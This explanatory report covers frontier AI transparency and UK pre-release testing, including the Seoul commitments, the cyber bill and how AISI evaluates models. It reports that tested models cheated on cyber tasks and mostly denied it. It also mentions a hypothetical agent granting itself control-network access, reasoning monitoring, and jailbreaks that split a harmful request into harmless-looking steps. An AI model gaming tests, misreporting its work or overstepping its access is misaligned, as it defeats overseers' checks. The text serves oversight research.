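# Transparency requirements for frontier AI releases: pre-release testing by the UK and other AI safety institutes, and what the public is told

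## What does transparency mean when a new AI model is released?

Transparency requirements for frontier AI are the laws, agreements and customs that determine what an AI company discloses about a new model, to whom and when. For example, a company might lend an unreleased model to government scientists, file a report with a regulator, or publish a long document about the model's risks on the day customers can first use it. Governments began to organise these practices in November 2023. Several jurisdictions now have laws, but much of this is still voluntary.

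A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft a contract, unlike a system built for a single job such as predicting the shapes of proteins. The frontier moves as models improve, so a frontier model from 2023 is now far behind it. Laws need a more precise definition, based on the computing power used in training, the model's capability or the size of the developer, which is the company that trains the model and decides whether to release it.

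### From training to release

In training, a developer runs vast amounts of text, code and other data through a network and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until the output is good. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. The result is a file of weights. The stages after training differ in who may run that file or ask the model questions.

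The first users of a new model generally work for its developer. During this stage, called internal deployment, staff use the model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor, often before anyone outside the company has seen it. Internal deployment used to attract little notice, but that has changed. In late November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models". It also said there was evidence of this speeding up development, according to a transcript of Burnham's session with a committee of MPs, published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Rules that apply only from the day of public release do not cover internal deployment.

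Next, a developer may give access to selected partners, such as security firms, large customers or government testers. A US executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days' access to a model before its release. *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that earlier drafts set 90 days. A power company can use those 30 days to search its own systems for weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. Strictly, partner access is already a kind of release, since people outside the company can use the model, but officials normally use "pre-release" to mean before ordinary customers get access.

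General release usually means that people use the model through an app or a programming interface while the weights stay on the developer's computers. The developer can then watch for abuse, tighten the model's restrictions or withdraw it. With an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and loses all three of these controls. Users can run the model on their own machines and remove its restrictions, and nobody can recall the copies.

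Governments often test open-weight models last. The US government's testing centre assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after its release on 16 June 2026, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. So if testers find a dangerous hacking ability in a closed model today, it is reasonable to expect a freely downloadable model to have it within a year.

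*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute wrote after about a year of testing, lists changes that can make a model more capable after release. A developer may connect the model to web search or other software, let it take in longer documents, or allow customers to train it further. Outsiders may also find better ways to use it. The institute suggested testing a model at intervals throughout its life, which would also mean that a description published on release day needs revising.

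### Tests, safeguards and the documents about them

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. One common form is the "capture the flag" task. Evaluators hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a computer system, give the model hacking tools and let it try to break in on its own. Scoring is easy to automate because the model either finds the flag or does not.

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. For example, the developer may train the model to refuse requests for instructions to make a nerve agent, or a separate filter may block the answer before it reaches the user. A model's abilities and safeguards need to be tested separately, because a model that refuses all dangerous questions may still be able to answer them, and a user who finds a way round the refusal will get those answers.

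It can be hard to tell whether a model's safeguard is working or missing. The data company Scale AI worked with the US government centre on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. They got about half the questions right, and the best got about two-thirds. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered. Most people who ask how to synthesise a compound have good reasons, but the models were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, which is more worrying.

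Developers describe all this in two kinds of document. The first, a safety framework, is a standing policy on which risks the company tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. A framework might commit the company to hold back any model that could give a novice real help in making a biological weapon until expert attackers have tried and failed to get past its filters. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published early safety policies in October 2023, and a larger group promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks.

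A system card, also called a model card or transparency report, covers one model and is released with it. It might state that the model solved 30 of 40 hacking tasks where its predecessor solved 22, and that it refused 97 of 100 plainly harmful requests. The developer writes both the card and the framework, so readers depend on the developer to choose which tests to run and what to report. That dependence is a major argument for independent testing.

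In *Early lessons*, the AI Security Institute judged the science too immature for an outside evaluation to certify a system as safe. A clean result means that the testers did not find the danger they were looking for with the time and access they had.

### One finding, three audiences

Safety information about a model can go to a government tester in confidence, to a regulator with legal powers, or to the public, and what each receives can differ greatly. Suppose, for example, that some weeks before release, evaluators find that a new model can break into a typical company network and copy its customer database. It succeeds in six out of ten attempts and takes about four hours. The model refuses if a user asks for this outright, but complies if the user breaks the request into harmless-looking steps.

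A government tester who works with the developer in confidence might see nearly all of this, including the logs of every attempt, the software flaw that the model exploited and the exact wording that got past the refusal. The tester can then repeat the experiment, show the developer what to fix and warn the officials who defend government networks, but usually cannot stop the release.

The regulator would probably get a summary. In it, the developer might state that the model has crossed the company's own threshold for serious cyber risk, that the company has added a filter and closer monitoring, and that it considers the remaining risk acceptable. This would give an engineer less to work with, but the law may give a regulator powers that a tester lacks: to demand the missing detail, to compare the company's conduct with its published framework, and to penalise a false statement.

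The public might read in the system card that the model "shows improved performance on cybersecurity tasks", that the company has strengthened its safeguards, and perhaps that a government institute took part in testing. All of this would be true, but a hospital deciding whether to worry could not tell from it whether the model succeeded six times in ten or once in a hundred, or whether the strengthened safeguards worked.

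Some of the difference between these versions is easy to defend. Nobody should publish wording that still defeats a safeguard, or describe a software flaw before its owner has fixed it. Tests also become less useful when they circulate. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that governments need their own because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning they do well on familiar questions without getting better at the underlying skill. But these reasons don't justify withholding everything in the invented case. The success rate would not help an attacker, nor would the number of days the testers had or the developer's response to their findings. If those stay private, the likelier explanations are commercial caution and a tester's wish to be invited back.

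Governments can publish figures of this sort without showing readers how to carry out an attack. In July 2026, US and UK testers jointly issued *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It includes success rates, with margins of error, for Kimi K3 and other models on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop a complete working attack from a known vulnerability.

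Information given to one audience can later reach another. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the November letter on AI companies signed by the institute's directors, began as advice to Burnham alone. The day after it arrived, he read parts of it aloud to MPs and promised to publish it that afternoon. The passage he chose was about the industry as a whole, and such a passage is easier to make public than a result about one company's unreleased product.

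### How the institutes came about

Most of the government testers work for organisations known in the field as AI safety institutes, though their official names vary. These institutes go back to a summit that the UK held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) presented as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI.

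A smaller group discussed testing on the second day of the summit. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, but not China, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the governments committed to developing state-led evaluation "depending on their circumstances", and the companies agreed to support independent testing of their next models, but nobody took on a legal duty. Several participants thought that the voluntary commitments would need a legal footing in due course. Some went further and suggested that, in certain circumstances, governments should presume a model dangerous until someone had proved it safe, or should begin testing during training. The summit left these ideas for later meetings, and they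 are still the main proposals for making the system compulsory.

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute the same day and called it the world's first. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, it grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team then about four months old. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The institute's remit ran from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the possibility that people lose control of AI altogether. The United States set up its own institute at about the same time, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement and technical standards.

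Both have since dropped "safety" from their names. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, with a new team on criminal misuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", in the words of the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Kyle insisted in the same announcement that the institute's work would not change. Its stated remit plainly had changed, since the 2023 version included bias, but its actual work seems to have changed less than the new name implies. In mid-2026 the institute still described itself as studying whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, whether people can keep control of them, and how they influence human beliefs, none of which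 is security in the ordinary sense.

The American institute has been renamed twice. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Carvao (2025) read this as a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation", while MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quoted a view that the mission was the same and only the name had changed. Then in September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and by late October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. As Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence,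 so the new name does not mean that the centre tests a more advanced kind of machine.

Ten other countries, including France and Japan, now have similar bodies, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). These institutes are usually research bodies, not regulators. CAISSI works through voluntary agreements with developers. AISI calls itself a research organisation within government and, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note, has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill. In October 2026, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". AISI co-issued the UK government press release that quotes him, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), but had no power to enforce what he said.

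## What does the UK ask of developers before release, and is any of it binding?

No British law requires a developer to let AISI test a model before release or to publish a safety document with it. The UK makes these requests through an international pledge, memoranda with individual companies, and ministers' statements. A government amendment to a cybersecurity bill could give regulators some power over developers, but the bill was still before Parliament in early December 2026.

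### The Seoul commitments

The most detailed requests are in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Four more, including Nvidia, had joined by early 2025. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them.

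Each signatory promises to set in advance a threshold for the severe risk it would consider intolerable, and to check how close its models come to it. If a new model reaches that threshold in testing, the company must add safeguards until the remaining risk falls below it. If the company cannot do this, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the strongest promise in the document, and Narayan told developers much the same in October 2026. But the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges the result. It should take advice on the threshold from "trusted actors", including its home government, "as appropriate".

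The wording on external testing is weaker. Signatories agree to assess risk before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. These assessments should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate", so a company that never invited an outside tester could say it had not thought one appropriate. Signatories also agree to follow a list of current best practices, which includes external red-teaming, where outsiders attack a system as a hostile user would. They also agree to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and others take part in assessing their models, which a company can do by stating that none took part.

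Signatories promise to be open with the public about how they carry out the other commitments, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" to an extent "disproportionate to the societal benefit". The exception for risk is easy to defend, but the commercial one is harder to apply because the commitments leave the company to weigh its own loss against the public's gain. A developer that gave its testers only a few days could withhold that number by calling it commercially sensitive, and nobody has the authority to overrule it.

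Signatories should still give the details they withhold from the public to trusted actors, "including their respective home governments or appointed body". A footnote defines the home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. That is the United States for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which is the signatory rather than its London-based subsidiary, Google DeepMind. So the UK helped to draft a promise of fuller disclosure to the US government in most of the important cases. AISI may also count as a trusted actor if the company chooses.

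Compliance has been partial. The signatories were to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, and that March METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published one. In August 2025 *TIME* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its commitments. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published the first model card about three weeks later. The company said it was honouring its commitments. No regulator or court was responsible for deciding who was right, and the dispute went no further than an open letter and a reply.

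### AISI's memoranda with developers

The Seoul commitments do not entitle AISI to see any particular model, so it has to reach an understanding with each company. Some of these are memorandums of understanding, which record what two parties intend to do but are usually not enforceable. The UK government signed one with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. Both are mainly about using AI in public services and the wider economy, but they also provide for work with AISI. OpenAI agreed to share technical information with AISI on capabilities and security risks.

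Google DeepMind has a memorandum with AISI itself, which the company announced in December 2025. It said it would share proprietary models, data and ideas with the institute, publish joint reports and hold regular technical discussions. The planned research included how to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which may show that the model is planning something its user did not ask for. The partners also planned to study whether a model can damage a person's wellbeing while following instructions correctly, and to simulate workplace tasks to predict how AI will affect jobs.

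This is more a research agreement than a testing agreement, and the announcement omits the terms that would matter most for a release. It does not specify how many days before release AISI must receive a model, which models are covered, who may publish the results, or what happens if AISI finds something alarming the day before a launch. AISI and Google may have settled these terms privately, but if Google handed over a model late, or not at all, an outsider could not tell whether it had broken the agreement.

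In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said that the UK government had spent several weeks in talks with AI companies and the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks ran from a gathering of AI developers that the King held at Dumfries House in Scotland to the UN General Assembly in New York, where Burnham spoke on 22 September. The need for weeks of talks suggests that the UK's access was not secure. US involvement also suggests that a developer's goodwill may no longer be enough, and that Washington has some influence over whether a British institute sees an American model.

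Narayan confirmed that AISI scientists were evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not say when they had received it, so it is unclear how much of that work came before release. He also told Parliament that "We cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies". AISI's hundred or so technical specialists give the government another way to judge the risks, but it still relies on the companies for access to the models.

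### The promised frontier AI bill

The present government came to power promising to change this. Labour's 2024 election manifesto offered "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, ministers committed only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and did not list an AI bill among those they intended to introduce.

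In November 2024, Kyle, then technology secretary, told a *Financial Times* conference that a bill would follow within a year. It would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and move AISI out of his department to make it more independent. If this had happened, the gaps in the memoranda would matter much less, because a company that withheld a model would be breaking the law.

No such bill appeared that year. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed it, partly because they wanted to stay close to the new Trump administration. By June, the newspaper reported, Kyle preferred a broader bill that would also cover copyright but would have to wait for the next session of Parliament. The broader bill was bound to take longer, because musicians, publishers and AI companies had been fighting over copyright for years, while few people outside the industry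 object to testing a handful of models for dangerous abilities.

More recent statements leave legislation possible but do not commit to this bill. In September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. Such powers would let the government act once it knew a system was dangerous, whereas Kyle's idea, a duty to submit models for testing, would help it find out. The UK government quoted Narayan in October as promising to "legislate wherever necessary". On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office's statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) promised to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but did not mention a bill on frontier developers.

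### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

When the government introduced this bill in November 2025, its original purpose was to update the Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018, which set security rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the bill extends the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and raises the fines. In the version first introduced, fines could reach £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

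It was unclear whether any of this applied to AI models. In an August 2026 list of proposed Lords amendments, published by UK Parliament, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's definition of a relevant digital service, after search engines. According to their explanatory note, the amendment was meant to probe whether the definition already included generative AI models, such as large language models and AI agents. Peers often table such amendments to make a minister explain the text, without expecting to change it.

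On 12 October Narayan said the government was considering how to strengthen the bill's regime so that people could better understand, and guard against, "AI cyber and loss of control risks". He mentioned near misses in particular. For example, an AI agent at a power company might give itself access to the control network, and an engineer might shut it down before it interrupts the power supply. The company may not have to report the incident, though other power companies would want to know about it.

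The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment would help the government understand how AI-related security incidents occur and prevent them from happening again. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow. The same package would limit information sharing abroad to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

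Smith (2026) reads the clause much more widely in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece in *UnHerd*. Smith argues that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse. If an energy company or a data centre uses a model, or builds on an open-weight one, the model's developer could become a "critical supplier" under the bill and so come under the regime.

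These accounts are easy to reconcile, because Telecompaper summarises the purpose of the amendment, while Smith is worried about the powers. To find out why an agent went wrong inside a water company, investigators may well need to see the developer's logs and run the model themselves. The 2018 regulations already let inspectors test a regulated company or direct it to carry out the tests. Smith's point about open weights is more doubtful. As first introduced, the bill allowed regulators to designate only companies that supply an essential service directly. A developer whose model anyone can download, without a contract or even an email, does not easily fit that description.

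Even on Smith's reading, the clause would not create a general system of testing before release. It would cover a developer only if an essential service used its model, which normally happens after release. Perhaps a regulator could also ask a company that already supplies hospitals about its next model, but that would depend largely on the secondary legislation. A new developer with no customers among Britain's essential services would have no obligations to the regulator under the clause. The clause could still matter a good deal to the largest developers, whose models are used almost everywhere.

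Smith's first objection is that the government brought the clause in at the last stage for substantive amendments, so a single Monday was probably the only real chance to examine it. This is a fair complaint, and the reliance on secondary legislation adds to it, since Parliament can usually only accept or reject such rules as a whole. The second objection is that Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models, so it has much to lose if companies decide that a British launch is not worth the trouble. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Those figures predate the clause and so cannot measure its effect, but they do show that companies were already willing to delay or withhold releases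 in Britain.

Other critics think the bill does too little. A House of Lords committee on national resilience warned in November that it falls short of the security standards the country needs, according to *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). The committee wanted a wider scope, and regulators with enough staff and money to enforce the rules. Staff and money would also be important for enforcing any duty on AI developers, because a water or energy regulator has little reason to employ people who can evaluate a frontier model and would probably have to borrow them from AISI.

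By late November the two Houses of Parliament were settling their differences over the bill's text. Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records a Commons vote on 24 November on whether to reject Amendment 108, one of the Lords' changes. Six days later the Prime Minister's Office was still promising to pass the bill. It also promised to table another amendment, committing the government to review whether its own services should come under the new rules. It made this second promise after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham suspected AI tools had made possible.

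### Advice, a letter and four guardrails

While ministers were considering the bill, AISI relied on persuasion. On 12 October, the day of Narayan's statement, it published the post *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, in which it said it did not want to mandate requirements. This fits AISI's position, since it depends on invitations from developers, who may be less frank with scientists who seem to be drafting rules for them. But guidance can become more binding over time. If Parliament ever required developers to take reasonable precautions, a regulator would need some account of what reasonable developers do, and AISI's guidance would be an obvious source.

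Another weakness of voluntary disclosure is that outsiders often cannot check it, and the UK government announced work on this problem that day. It described verification as a new field for checking claims about how developers have built and tested their systems, and promised details of its support in the coming months. Narayan said the government would explore what British expertise in computer hardware could contribute. In principle, equipment inside a data centre could record how much computing a training run used, and an inspector could compare the record with the company's report. Tools like these would make a disclosure law more effective, because a regulator could catch a false statement without waiting for a whistleblower.

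AISI's tone was more urgent by 29 November, when de Zoete and Burnikell's letter warned Burnham about safety methods as well as the speed of development. According to The Straits Times' summary in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), current methods have "significant limitations", and there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. This matters for the Seoul commitments, under which a company may go ahead if it judges that its safeguards keep the risk below its threshold. If nobody can show that the safeguards will work on the next model, that judgement is partly a guess, and the public has a stronger claim to know how the company made it.

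Burnham responded the next day before the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and also wrote to its members in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026). He called for urgent international agreement on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in a sentence or so each:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
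- Developers should be open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and should report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public should be confident that AI is a force for good, which includes building it for science and medicine and keeping it away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham's guardrails on openness and independent checking would go further than the commitments companies made in Seoul. The companies did not promise to report incidents quickly, and their promise on outside involvement was much weaker. Burnham's version also has no exception for commercial secrets, but it is very short, and governments and companies tend to add exceptions when they negotiate the details. The phrase "independent experts can check" might mean anything from a month with an unrestricted model to an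 afternoon with the company's own test results.

Burnham hopes to turn the guardrails into a "Manchester Compact" when the UK chairs the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. Before the group's next meeting, in Miami, AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a compact could cover nearly every frontier developer, which a British statute could not easily do. But both countries would have to agree to the text, and G20 agreements are normally political promises that members cannot enforce against one another.

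For now, Burnham has asked the companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. He spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday before the hearing and planned to call the head of OpenAI. The Prime Minister's Office also cited another £500 million in the Budget for a group of projects that includes frontier AI testing.

| Request | Addressee | Audience | Force in early December 2026 |
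|---|---|---|---|
| Set risk thresholds and publish a safety framework (Seoul commitments) | Signatory companies | The public, with exceptions for risk and commercial sensitivity | Voluntary |
| Share the details withheld from the public (Seoul commitments) | Signatory companies | Home governments and other trusted actors | Voluntary |
| Give AISI access to models before release | Individual frontier developers | AISI, in confidence | Voluntary; full terms not public |
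| Submit models for testing (bill promised in 2024) | Developers of the most powerful models | AISI | No law passed |
| Help the government to understand AI-related security incidents (cyber bill amendment) | Essential services and, on Smith's reading, developers that supply them | Regulators and the government | Not yet law; would also need secondary legislation |
| Follow AISI's technical best practice | Frontier developers | No required audience | Advice |
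| Disclose risks, report incidents and allow independent checks (proposed Manchester Compact) | G20 governments and, through them, developers | Governments, independent experts and the public | Proposal for 2027 |

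## How does the UK AI Security Institute test a model before release?

Every pre-release test begins with the developer's agreement. AISI then prepares its tasks, gets access to the model, runs automated tests, brings in human experts, attacks the model's safeguards, and reports to the developer and the government. It has published a good deal about how it measures models but much less about its dealings with developers, including how long it usually gets to test a model.

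### Choosing a model and agreeing the terms

AISI concentrates on models that are likely to match or beat the best existing ones. It cannot measure a model's capabilities before it has access, so one guide is how much computing power went into training, since models trained with more are usually more capable. AISI acknowledged in *Early lessons* that this method could miss other risky systems. For example, a small model trained on virus genomes might need little computing power but still pose a biological risk.

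AISI's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), said in its annual report for 2025–26 that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and secured access agreements with the major developers. There is no public list of models that AISI asked for and did not get.

AISI and the developer settle the scope and timing of a test in private. AISI wants enough time to run its tests, check the results and report back before release, but it has published no typical number of days. The best public guide is how long AISI expects its own work to take. In 2024 it described three tiers of testing:

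| Tier | When AISI uses it | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | To look quickly for possible concerns | Automated tests | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
| Standard | When light tests suggest a worrying advance on earlier models | Custom prompts and attacks, some expert red teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | After a large jump in capability or worrying standard results | Full expert red teaming, sometimes studies with human participants | Several weeks |

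AISI called this an ideal it was still working towards. A model that went through every tier could easily need more than a month of testing. The developer of such a model also has a strong commercial reason to hurry, because customers will pay for a large jump in capability. If the developer allows only two weeks, AISI may have to stop partway through the standard tests. AISI's own problems can also delay testing. After a security incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could resume most of its testing only around the start of October 2026, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

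To save time, AISI staff write and review the tasks, the scoring rules and a draft of the report before the model arrives, a practice known as preregistration. They leave the final prompts open because they cannot know which will work best until they have tried the model. Preregistration also makes the results more trustworthy, since it is harder for staff to choose a flattering or alarming measure afterwards.

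Another way to gain time is to do most of the testing on a "proxy", an earlier version that resembles the final model. AISI was considering this in 2024 but said that nobody yet knew how to define "similar enough". In November 2025 it published results from a similar approach, testing a snapshot (a saved copy) of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from before its release. If a developer keeps training the model after saving the snapshot, the released model may be more capable than the one AISI tested.

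### Running the automated tests

Once the model arrives, AISI gives the test a code name and restricts the details to staff who need them. It asks for a version without refusal training as well as the one customers will use, so that refusals do not hide an ability. It also asks to talk regularly with the company's own evaluators, who already know which prompts and tools suit the model. AISI would like the company to guarantee that it will not log the test questions, because a developer that kept them could train the next model on the answers. It is not publicly known whether developers usually agree.

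AISI runs automated tests first because they are quick and broad. Some are sets of open-ended questions. A second model marks the answers against an expert-written rubric, and AISI compares its marks with those of human experts. In other tests, the model works as an agent, meaning it can use software tools, see the results and decide what to try next.

AISI tries to find the most a model can do, a process evaluators call elicitation. Staff vary the prompts, give the model different tools and sometimes train it further. They keep the tasks they practise on separate from the tasks they score. Even so, AISI said in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined user might.

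AISI sorts its capture-the-flag cybersecurity tasks into four levels, from tasks for a technical person with no security training to tasks for an expert with ten or more years' experience. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time by late 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks where the model has to carry out a whole attack instead of a single task.

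In biology and chemistry, AISI tests whether a model can give instructions, coach a user and troubleshoot failed experiments. It cannot safely ask someone to make a dangerous virus, so it uses harmless tasks that call for similar skills. This makes the results harder to interpret, because a model that helps a student copy a harmless piece of DNA might be much less useful for making a weapon, where the hard part could be obtaining the material or keeping it stable.

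Autonomy means the ability to carry out long tasks without human help. AISI divides its autonomy tests into three groups. The first tests skills that a model would need before it could do anything dangerous alone, the second tests simplified AI research, and the third tests simplified self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers. By the end of 2025, models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

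A model can pass a task without using the skill the task was meant to measure. For example, in a cyber task it might find the flag in a file that the evaluators had left behind, without breaking into anything. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI checked in July 2026 had cheated on cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. The pass rate alone doesn't show whether a model cheated, so staff also read transcripts, the full logs of what the model wrote and did. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes this as a growing part of AISI's work. Transcripts also help staff spot when a capable model failed because a tool did not work.

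### Expert red teaming and human studies

Automated tests show little about how a model would help a real person, so AISI also asks specialists to use it. Sometimes they follow a fixed scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, and record how much the model helps with each step. At other times they start with a broad goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far they get. The work is slow, and experts usually try each scenario only once. They may learn a lot about how a model could help a fraudster, but they cannot tell from one attempt how often it would do so.

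The most direct evidence comes from "uplift" studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. In one study, AISI found that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, a step in producing it from genetic material. People who can write such a procedure may still be unable to carry it out.

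Uplift studies take too long for most pre-release tests, and AISI has not published how many of its tests have included one. It uses these studies mainly to interpret the results of its quicker tests. If novices do much better with a model that scored 60% on an automated biology test, AISI has a reason to worry about the next model that scores 60%.

### How a small compute budget can hide a capability

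Test results depend heavily on how much computing power a model may use during the test. Evaluators usually measure this in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. When an agent reaches its token limit, the test stops, and an unfinished task counts as a failure.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that small token budgets understate what recent models can do. AISI worked on it with Irregular, a company that also tests AI models. In July, AISI published a wider study, *More compute, more capability*, which covers software, mathematics and healthcare as well as hacking. About 8% of the tasks in its cyber suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some needed 50 million. An evaluator who stopped at 5 million would have recorded all of these as tasks the model could not do.

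The effect on a model's "time horizon" is larger. AISI estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, and the horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the most capable models, the horizon was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million.

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can reliably complete hacking tasks that would take an expert eight hours. The cheaper test puts the model at two hours, so the developer can release it without the safeguards and still keep its promise, but the more expensive test puts the same model well past eight hours.

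A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these tend to be the ones that matter most for safety. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones. Over the past year, progress in hacking looked about 60% steeper when AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task instead of 2.5 million.

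More computing power does not improve results on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running an attack to see if it succeeds. A low-budget test is still useful because it shows what someone with little money could do today. But the price of tokens keeps falling, so anyone may soon be able to afford what only a wealthy attacker can this year.

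AISI now tests frontier models at several budgets and is trying to find the smallest one that gives a reliable answer. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Longer runs also make the problem of time worse, because they take up days that a developer may not be willing to give.

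### From a score to a judgement about risk

A score means little until AISI connects it to a way of causing harm, so staff map the steps an attacker would take and ask where a model could help. To hold a hospital to ransom, for instance, a gang must get into the network, move between machines, find the important files and lock them. A model that is very good at getting in but very poor at moving between machines would be less dangerous than its best score suggests, unless the gang already has someone who can do the rest.

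AISI then compares the model with human experts or novices and with earlier models. In 2024, its long-term aim was still to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that should trigger action, and to decide in advance which results would cross them. AISI has not published a formula for turning scores into a level of risk, so its conclusions depend partly on expert opinion. This is defensible in so young a field, but two careful evaluators could give a minister different advice from the same results.

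### Attacking the safeguards and reporting the results

Red teamers test a model's safeguards by looking for "jailbreaks", which are ways of wording a request so that the model answers when it should refuse. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works on many different harmful requests.

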